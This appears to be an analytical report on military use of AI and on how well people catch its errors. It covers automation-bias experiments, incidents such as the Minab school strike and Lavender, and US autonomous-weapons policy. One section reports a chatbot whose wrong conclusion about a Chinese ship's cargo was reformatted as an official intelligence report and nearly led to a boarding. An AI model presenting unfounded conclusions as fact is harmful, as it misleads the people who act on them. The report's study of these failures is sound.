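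Such exercises can uncover problems the organisers had not thought to test for. But 800 findings do not give an error rate, because participants look for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. To find out whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for example, an auditor would have to submit matched cases that differ only in the patient's sex and have doctors grade the answers without knowing the patient's sex. A medical exercise also provides little evidence about targeting software, which uses different data and makes different errors.

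### The comparison with human judgement

A common reply to this evidence is that people are biased too. Bruun and Bo accept that biased assumptions have led to terrible military decisions throughout history. People also recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, and some studies suggest that current software matches faces better than the typical person does. An agency that rejected a biased algorithm could end up relying on officers who are less accurate and at least as biased.

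Software is also easier to audit. The National Physical Laboratory could run thousands of searches at five thresholds and measure the error rate for each group, which would be slow and expensive with human examiners. Engineers can then change the software and repeat the test. The chief scientist who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists said NIST's evaluations had helped the company identify and reduce racial differences.

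This advantage depends on someone knowing the right answers and acting on the results. The right answers are hard to establish when fighters don't wear uniforms. The British police had them, but then reversed the change that had reduced the bias. A biased model also repeats the same error wherever a force installs it, whereas a prejudiced analyst affects only the cases he or she handles.

A fair comparison would give people and software the same images and break down both sets of errors by group. It would also test the two together, because agencies usually have a person check the software's matches. The federation's review found that combining them is sometimes less accurate than using the software alone, partly because faces that are hard for software are often hard for people too.

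## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

Armed forces, police and border agencies usually rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes before anyone acts on them. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how well people do this, mostly by giving volunteers a task along with advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they follow it.

### Errors of omission and commission

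Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. If software marks vehicles in drone video, an analyst makes an error of commission by accepting a box wrongly drawn around an ambulance, and an error of omission by overlooking a launcher because the software did not mark it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which a person rejects the machine's answer even though it is better than their own.

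*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found that people using software that flags prescribing mistakes missed the ones it had not flagged and acted on false alerts. But correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would also have done harm.

Following wrong advice does not by itself prove bias. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 70 per cent of vehicles correctly, the software identifies 90 per cent, and the analyst cannot tell which of its answers are doubtful. The analyst does best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. The clearest evidence of bias therefore comes from tasks in which people could have checked the answer themselves.

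### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their visible features. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

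Participants gave a first answer and, in most cases, then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so the rate after a disagreement was probably much higher.

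People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern because they expected beginners to distrust AI, people with a little knowledge to overestimate it, and people with more knowledge to recognise its limits.

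The curve is weaker evidence for training than it may appear, because nobody assigned participants to learn about AI, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so few were near the top. A lower switching rate also isn't necessarily better, because some switches correct a mistake. There is more direct support among participants who had done badly when practising. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

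After adjustment for other factors, describing the AI as extensively tested made people only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers following its advice. The description had a larger effect on people who already trusted AI. More skilled people changed their answers less often. The rate was 18 per cent among those who got every practice round right and over 25 per cent among those who got none right.

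### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide.

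| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the error being counted could not occur. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower than the public's.

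Kahn and colleagues count failures to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They stress that aversion can be just as harmful, citing the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct reading before shooting down an airliner in 1988. But their figures probably overstate aversion. The number of rounds matches the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, and about half of that advice was correct. That would mean the cadets "rejected" almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Many had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

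The cadets also responded more than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, compared with 11.7 and 11.4 per cent for the public. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, but cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures. Responding to a test record is sensible as long as the record still applies. A cadet who trusts a detector because it passed tests in the desert could be misled when using it in the jungle.

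Military education may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't establish this. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds correct compared with 52 per cent. But neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets may instead have been more reluctant to change their minds. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries.

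The experiment differs from real targeting in several ways. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They judged ten aircraft, whereas an analyst may review detections for hours. They also had little experience of targeting, and serving analysts might do better or worse. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not how often people miss targets because the software missed them.

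### Advice that people cannot check

People follow wrong advice much more often when they are unsure and have no way to verify it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then made a final identification and decided whether to fire a missile.

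When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot had told them that it was fallible, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

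These rates are not directly comparable with the 18 per cent for the public in the West Point study, which includes rounds where the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer and participants did not have to change it. The gap is still large, plausibly because people in the aircraft task could look again at the wings and tail, while those in the drone task had only an uncertain memory. People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it (66 out of 100 on average) than those who changed theirs (49).

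Much military review probably falls between these two tasks. An analyst can look again at a drone image but cannot easily verify a score that combines phone records, movements and informants' reports. Neither group in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments consisted of military personnel, and the task did not imitate real targeting procedures.

### Why accurate systems weaken review

A more accurate system gives a reviewer fewer errors to catch, but it can make the reviewer less likely to catch the ones that remain. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, and a person who has checked two hundred correct answers has learned that it rarely turns up an error.

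*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) compared advice that was 65 per cent reliable with advice that was 90 per cent reliable, in a task where participants chose uncrewed vehicles. Participants were worse at rejecting wrong advice from the more reliable system. Showing them more of the system's reasoning helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable system, but they were still worse at rejecting it from the more reliable one.

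Wrong advice can mislead experts too. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists, and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't separate the effect of that reliable start from the effect of wrong advice in general.

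A good system can make people more accurate even when they rely on it too much. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of 40 clinicians who checked knee scans for torn ligaments. AI advice raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, though the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias.

The greater danger is a system that is right until conditions change. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a medical example in which a usually reliable system gives a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar case and a busy clinician does not question it. The Air Force recogniser, which continued to report high confidence while mostly wrong, could similarly mislead an analyst who had seen it perform well elsewhere.

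People notice when automated advice becomes less reliable, but slowly. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses three experiments in which students classified ships with automated advice. After each decision, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next piece would be. The advice's reliability changed without warning, in one condition falling from 90 to 30 per cent for 40 decisions. On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true figure and never fully reached it.

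One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues tested, the delta rule, illustrates the lag:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how quickly a person learns. If α is 0.1 and reliability drops from 90 to 30 per cent, the person's estimate will still average about 51 per cent after ten decisions and 37 per cent after twenty. This assumes feedback after every decision, but analysts in a new theatre may wait weeks to learn whether a detection was correct. Without any feedback, the estimate would stay at 90 per cent.

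Workload may increase reliance as well. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 active-duty US military aviators managing several simulated flight tasks at once. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch on automation when their workload was higher, but the trust they reported in questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. The sample may have been too small to detect a moderate link, but an agency still should not assume that operators who say they are sceptical of automation will use it less. Using the automation also improved the aviators' scores, so following the prompts was often the right choice.

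### Training and warnings

Warning people that a system makes mistakes seems to help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced how far people adopted a biased AI's errors in a fictitious medical task. This matters because *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found that people kept making a biased system's errors after the researchers had taken the system away. An analyst who works unaided after a detector fails may therefore still repeat its mistakes.

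In *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on hiring, people who had heard about system errors clicked to open detailed information about candidates an average of 22 times in the first task, compared with 12 in the control group. A third group, reminded that they were responsible for the decision, averaged only 14.5 clicks. BrainFacts also reports that stressing responsibility did not help. The groups had only about 30 people each, and more clicks do not guarantee better decisions. But the result casts doubt on the common military safeguard of telling commanders that they remain accountable for what they approve.

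### Confidence labels and explanations

Showing people how confident a system is can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw a label on each piece of advice saying whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label showed lower confidence, these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, so the labels brought no overall improvement. If a change of conditions makes a system overconfident, its labels could discourage people from checking its advice.

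Showing the students how the system had reached its recommendation worked better. They used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. However, Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar information made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For a target recogniser, a useful explanation might therefore be a reference image beside the detection, because the analyst can compare the two quickly.

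### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This and similar methods are known as cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in single decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such methods failed in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

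The drone simulation also suggests that answering before seeing the advice gives limited protection. Holbrook and colleagues made every participant answer first, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. They had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped a little. An independent judgement probably protects best when reviewers have good evidence of their own and enough time to examine it. Recording the first answer also lets an agency see how often the software changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

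A system can also withhold advice in some cases, leaving the person to decide alone. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the remaining advice, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it, so the experiment did not test whether people became better at catching mistakes. A target recogniser that gave no answer in unfamiliar terrain would spare its reviewers some errors, but only if it could detect that the terrain was unfamiliar. If experienced analysts then trusted its other answers more, they might be less likely to question the remaining errors.

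## Incidents in military and intelligence use

In most experiments on automation bias, a person working alone judges a machine's advice. In an armed force, an error may pass through many people and several databases before anyone acts on it. Investigations and press reports of real incidents describe parts of that path.

### Two cases from before learned systems

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which followed programmed rules, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation found that the equipment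 had worked properly, and blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Critics thought the system's design had contributed, because the main screens did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Crews of the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq by trusting wrong classifications. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Both times, the system's rules had classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. British investigators found that the rules for recognising one type of missile were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. They also found that the Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

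Neither the Patriot nor the Vincennes's combat system had learned from data, so neither case involved spurious learning. But the Patriot's rules failed much as a brittle detector does, because they worked badly in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The two cases also call for different remedies, since more human discretion might have saved the Tornado, while the Vincennes crew used their discretion to override correct data.

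### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. The magazine said that the system had marked up to 37,000 people, that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, that the military considered this error rate tolerable, and that officers spent less than a minute checking each target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI, examines the claims.

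A ten per cent error rate would mean that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people, but the true number of errors depends on who counts as a member of an armed group. One of the magazine's sources said that the training examples had included civil defence workers. If the officers who checked Lavender's output used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. The ten per cent figure also covers only people whom the system marked, so it doesn't show how many fighters the system missed.

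The Israeli military responded that its tools only help analysts manage intelligence and find correlations in existing data. RUSI argues that even such a tool would be a decision-support system, and that analysts would need to know how reliable its correlations are. The harm from a 10 per cent error rate would depend on how carefully analysts checked the names. If they investigated every name independently, they could have removed many of the mistakes before a strike. If they only glanced at each name, about 10 per cent of the approved targets would still have been wrong.

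RUSI says the reported short reviews probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue. It also takes the number of strikes as a sign that people did not examine every target thoroughly. That number is weak evidence about Lavender in particular, because a military can also strike quickly by working through targets that its analysts identified before the war. RUSI notes that Israel had a bank of such targets and apparently used it up.

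An outsider would need the list of people Lavender marked, the criteria it used and independent evidence of what each person did to measure its accuracy. The Israeli military has not released this information, and a person's death in a strike does not prove that he was a fighter. RUSI calls the facts in the magazine's report contentious and notes continuing disagreement about what the systems could do and how the military used them. If the officers' account is right, the Lavender case involved both biased labels and automation bias. No public evidence shows whether Lavender was also brittle, though RUSI found no indication that the military corrected the model while using it.

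### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the base, as Livingstone reported. Most public information about the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Many other outlets have repeated those two accounts, so their agreement adds little evidence.

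The site had changed long before the strike. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. US intelligence databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. The tool had no link to the official database that planners use to develop targets. Other people reviewed the same building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

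The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists, so one missing update could leave a school classified as a military site and keep it off the no-strike list.

Records tend to be oldest for places that analysts had little reason to watch. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to a former senior intelligence official. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical entries for that country. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. MIDB does not learn from data, but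 the resulting errors affect some places more than others, as they do with a biased learned system.

### Why the reviews did not catch the error

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, which left planners only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. US forces reportedly struck over 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the school site, according to The New Indian Express's summary of a later Bloomberg report. Confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout.

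Adding reviewers gives much less protection if they all rely on the same source. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a wrong classification. If they work from separate evidence, all five will miss about one wrong classification in 3,000 (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003). If all five accept what one database lists, they will usually make the same mistake, and the chance that they all miss it stays close to 20 per cent.

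Outdated imagery cannot fully explain the failure. The targeting officers reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019. The separate entrances and play area had been there for at least two years by then, so someone who looked closely at the imagery might have questioned the classification.

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report that the targeting systems marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes based on these records anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency". US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

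If CNN's sources are right, people with authority set aside a correct signal, as happened on the Vincennes. But the commanders may have believed the warning and accepted the risk, whereas the Vincennes crew misread the situation. CNN's account is hard to reconcile with the high confidence that Bloomberg described. Perhaps so many records carried the same warning that reviewers stopped treating it as a reason to doubt any particular target.

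The military has a further check called target vetting, in which officials consider new imagery and any disagreement about a site. Vetting could have alerted officials to the analyst's remark. The Pentagon's targeting rules make it optional, though one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, vetted targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it vetted the school.

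By then the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who specialised in preventing civilian deaths. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. About 200 people had worked on it, according to former personnel, and the administration cut around 90 per cent of the mission. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, although it later refilled a few posts. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

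The cuts would have mattered even if the remaining adviser had tried to review every target. One adviser working 12 hours a day for five days would have had 3.6 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while a team of ten dividing the targets would have had 36 minutes for each. The five days are an assumption, since the reports say only that planners had a matter of days.

### Maven's part in the strike

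Planners used Maven to prioritize the targets. According to Bloomberg, some military personnel also expected it to identify inconsistent or outdated intelligence. If they took the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was sound, they made an error of omission like those in the automation bias experiments. It is not publicly known whether Maven could check for outdated records at the time.

Palantir denies that its software was responsible, saying that there is no evidence it was at fault and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Bloomberg reported that Palantir later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. This does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, since it may have worked as specified without these checks. Palantir has a commercial interest in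 blaming the data, and officials have an interest in blaming the software. There is no public data on how often the new functions catch mistakes.

There is no public evidence that an AI model chose the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) does cite a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. But Maven could have recommended it because the database listed it as military, without any model examining a picture of the building. In the same article, retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision.

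The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It added that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In the later Vals tests, Claude and other models marked the school on satellite photographs, but this does not show that any model did so before the strike.

On the known facts, Minab is therefore not a case of brittleness or spurious learning. Planners using a paper file could have made the same mistake from the same old record. By speeding up the process and giving some staff false reassurance, software may have made the error less likely to be caught.

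AI could also help prevent such errors. Some targeting experts hope that an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps would flag suspicious entries for a person to check, and the Pentagon has begun a similar project. But if the check wrongly flagged 20 per cent of 1,000 targets, analysts would have to investigate 200 extra cases within a few days.

### Competing accounts and an unpublished investigation

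A UN fact-finding mission gave a different explanation in September 2026. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also found that the missile had hit its intended point of impact, the school building, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

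The mission's explanation and the one about the old record could both be true. Planners who thought a commander was inside would have had less reason to question the building's military classification. But if the report about the commander prompted the attack, correcting the database might not have prevented it.

Reported death tolls also differ. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered an earlier toll of 168 to 156, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while Bloomberg gave an estimate of 120 children and nearly 200 people in all. The higher figures are probably wrong, because Airwars and the prosecutor both identified individual victims and their counts agree closely.

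The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it, and Centcom received the findings in April. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN that the first two stages of damage assessment had pointed to US responsibility within a week. The third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said the independent investigation had replaced it. Centcom also gave only a handful of officers access to interviews with the service members involved. According to Cohen's sources, commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used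 that information to avoid similar mistakes.

In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the investigation was nearly finished. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had reportedly told staff that the report would be withheld until at least after the 3 November elections. President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

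### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had produced the report's main conclusion. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account is based on four unnamed sources, and the other articles about the episode repeat it.

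Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes how the error arose. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

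Reformatting the chatbot's answer as a standard report may have done as much damage as the original error. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer knows where it came from and may ask for evidence. The finished report was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials called off the operation.

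Before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The public accounts don't explain why they looked again. Perhaps a plan to board a Chinese ship attracted more scrutiny than a single entry on a list of 1,000 targets.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the difference is small, because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Centcom did not immediately comment, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in Hawaii where the intelligence originated had issued a statement. One source's claim that the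 report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted.

The analyst's failure to notice the false answer is consistent with automation bias, but the cause of the false answer is unknown. The model may have filled a gap in the manifest with a guess or confused two shipments. It may also have relied on a misleading cue, since the United States was at war over Iran's nuclear programme and much of the material about ships in the region may have mentioned nuclear weapons. If the military kept the question and the documents, testers could remove the references to Iran's nuclear programme, rerun the question and check whether the error becomes less common.

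### Why incidents cannot give an error rate

The Minab and cargo ship cases show how an error can gain credibility as it moves through an organisation. At Minab, a person's doubt stayed in one tool while reviewers passed the old classification along to each other. In the ship case, a chatbot's guess became an official report. A laboratory test of a single model or a single user would probably have missed both problems, because they arose as information passed between people and databases.

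These cases do not show how often such errors happen. One confirmed mistake among the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days is only a minimum. The Minab strike became known because it killed more than a hundred children and Iran had strong reason to publicise it. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never become public. CNN's sources said that errors like the one about the ship had happened before, but the public accounts don't include a number.

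Secrecy hides successes as well as failures. If software had led planners to remove another school from the target list, that would probably be classified too. Officials who talk to reporters may also want to protect a commander, discredit a programme or force a change. The published incidents, like the field reports on Maven, are therefore not a representative sample.

An investigator with access to the records could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of targets. If fresh imagery and other independent evidence revealed no misidentified sites in a sample of 300, the true error rate would probably be below 1 per cent. That would still allow for up to 130 mistakes among 13,000 targets. The same method would work for intelligence reports written with AI, but only if the military keeps track of which reports those are. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials had to work out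 for themselves whether AI had been used.

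## What governments require before adoption, and what audits find

The most detailed American rules on military AI cover weapons that can choose their own targets. They don't cover planning software like Maven or chatbots like the one behind the false report on the Chinese ship. Those systems fall under less binding guidance, and government auditors found in October 2026 that the Pentagon had carried out only part of it.

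### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Semi-autonomous systems engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

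All these weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, a phrase the directive does not define. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, the officials must verify that tests covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's possible countermeasures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

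Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals but still need testing. Supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming attacks are also exempt if they are meant to hit objects rather than people. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had classified them as missiles, so a similar weapon might qualify for this exemption today even though its mistakes could kill aircrew.

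The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver, with its reason and expected duration, to the congressional defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

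DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive or to which weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever stopped a brittle system.

The directive may also have changed, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an adversary could trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

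A US Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to record the data and logic behind each target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could include some cases that never reach the press, but only if units report them.

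### How the directive treats brittleness, shortcuts and bias

Brittleness gets the most attention of the three failures. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those officials approved. A detector approved for the desert could need another review before being used in the jungle. But officials have to decide what counts as substantial, and the radar experiments showed that a 15-degree change in viewing angle can greatly reduce a network's accuracy.

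Testers must also confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", so the result depends on what those requirements include. If the requirements mention only clear weather, a detector can meet them without being tested in fog.

The directive does not require anyone to look for shortcuts, for example by running tests that hide the vehicle or swap the background. It does call for data sources that the relevant staff can audit, which would help an investigator. A live exercise with real tanks may seem realistic but still repeat the terrain, markings and camera positions of the training pictures.

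The directive addresses bias only by repeating the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One of them commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The directive doesn't define bias, list the groups or objects that testers should compare, or set an acceptable gap in error rates. If a recogniser marked 2 per cent of American tanks and 10 per cent of a partner's tanks as hostile, a tester couldn't use the principle to decide whether it had passed.

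The directive also doesn't give a maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so classified or unpublished documents may contain figures. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, since an error by an anti-missile gun at sea usually endangers fewer civilians than an error by a drone over a city.

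### Why decision-support systems fall outside the directive

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Software on a drone that finds tanks and proposes them to the operator as targets is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the testing rules apply. If the same software runs on a server and sends its detections to a planning team, which then assigns a missile, it is a decision-support system and the directive does not apply, even though a false detection can lead to the same strike.

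If such software were classed as a semi-autonomous weapon, it would need realistic testing, retesting after changes, and monitoring. It would still not need approval from the three senior officials, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that requirement.

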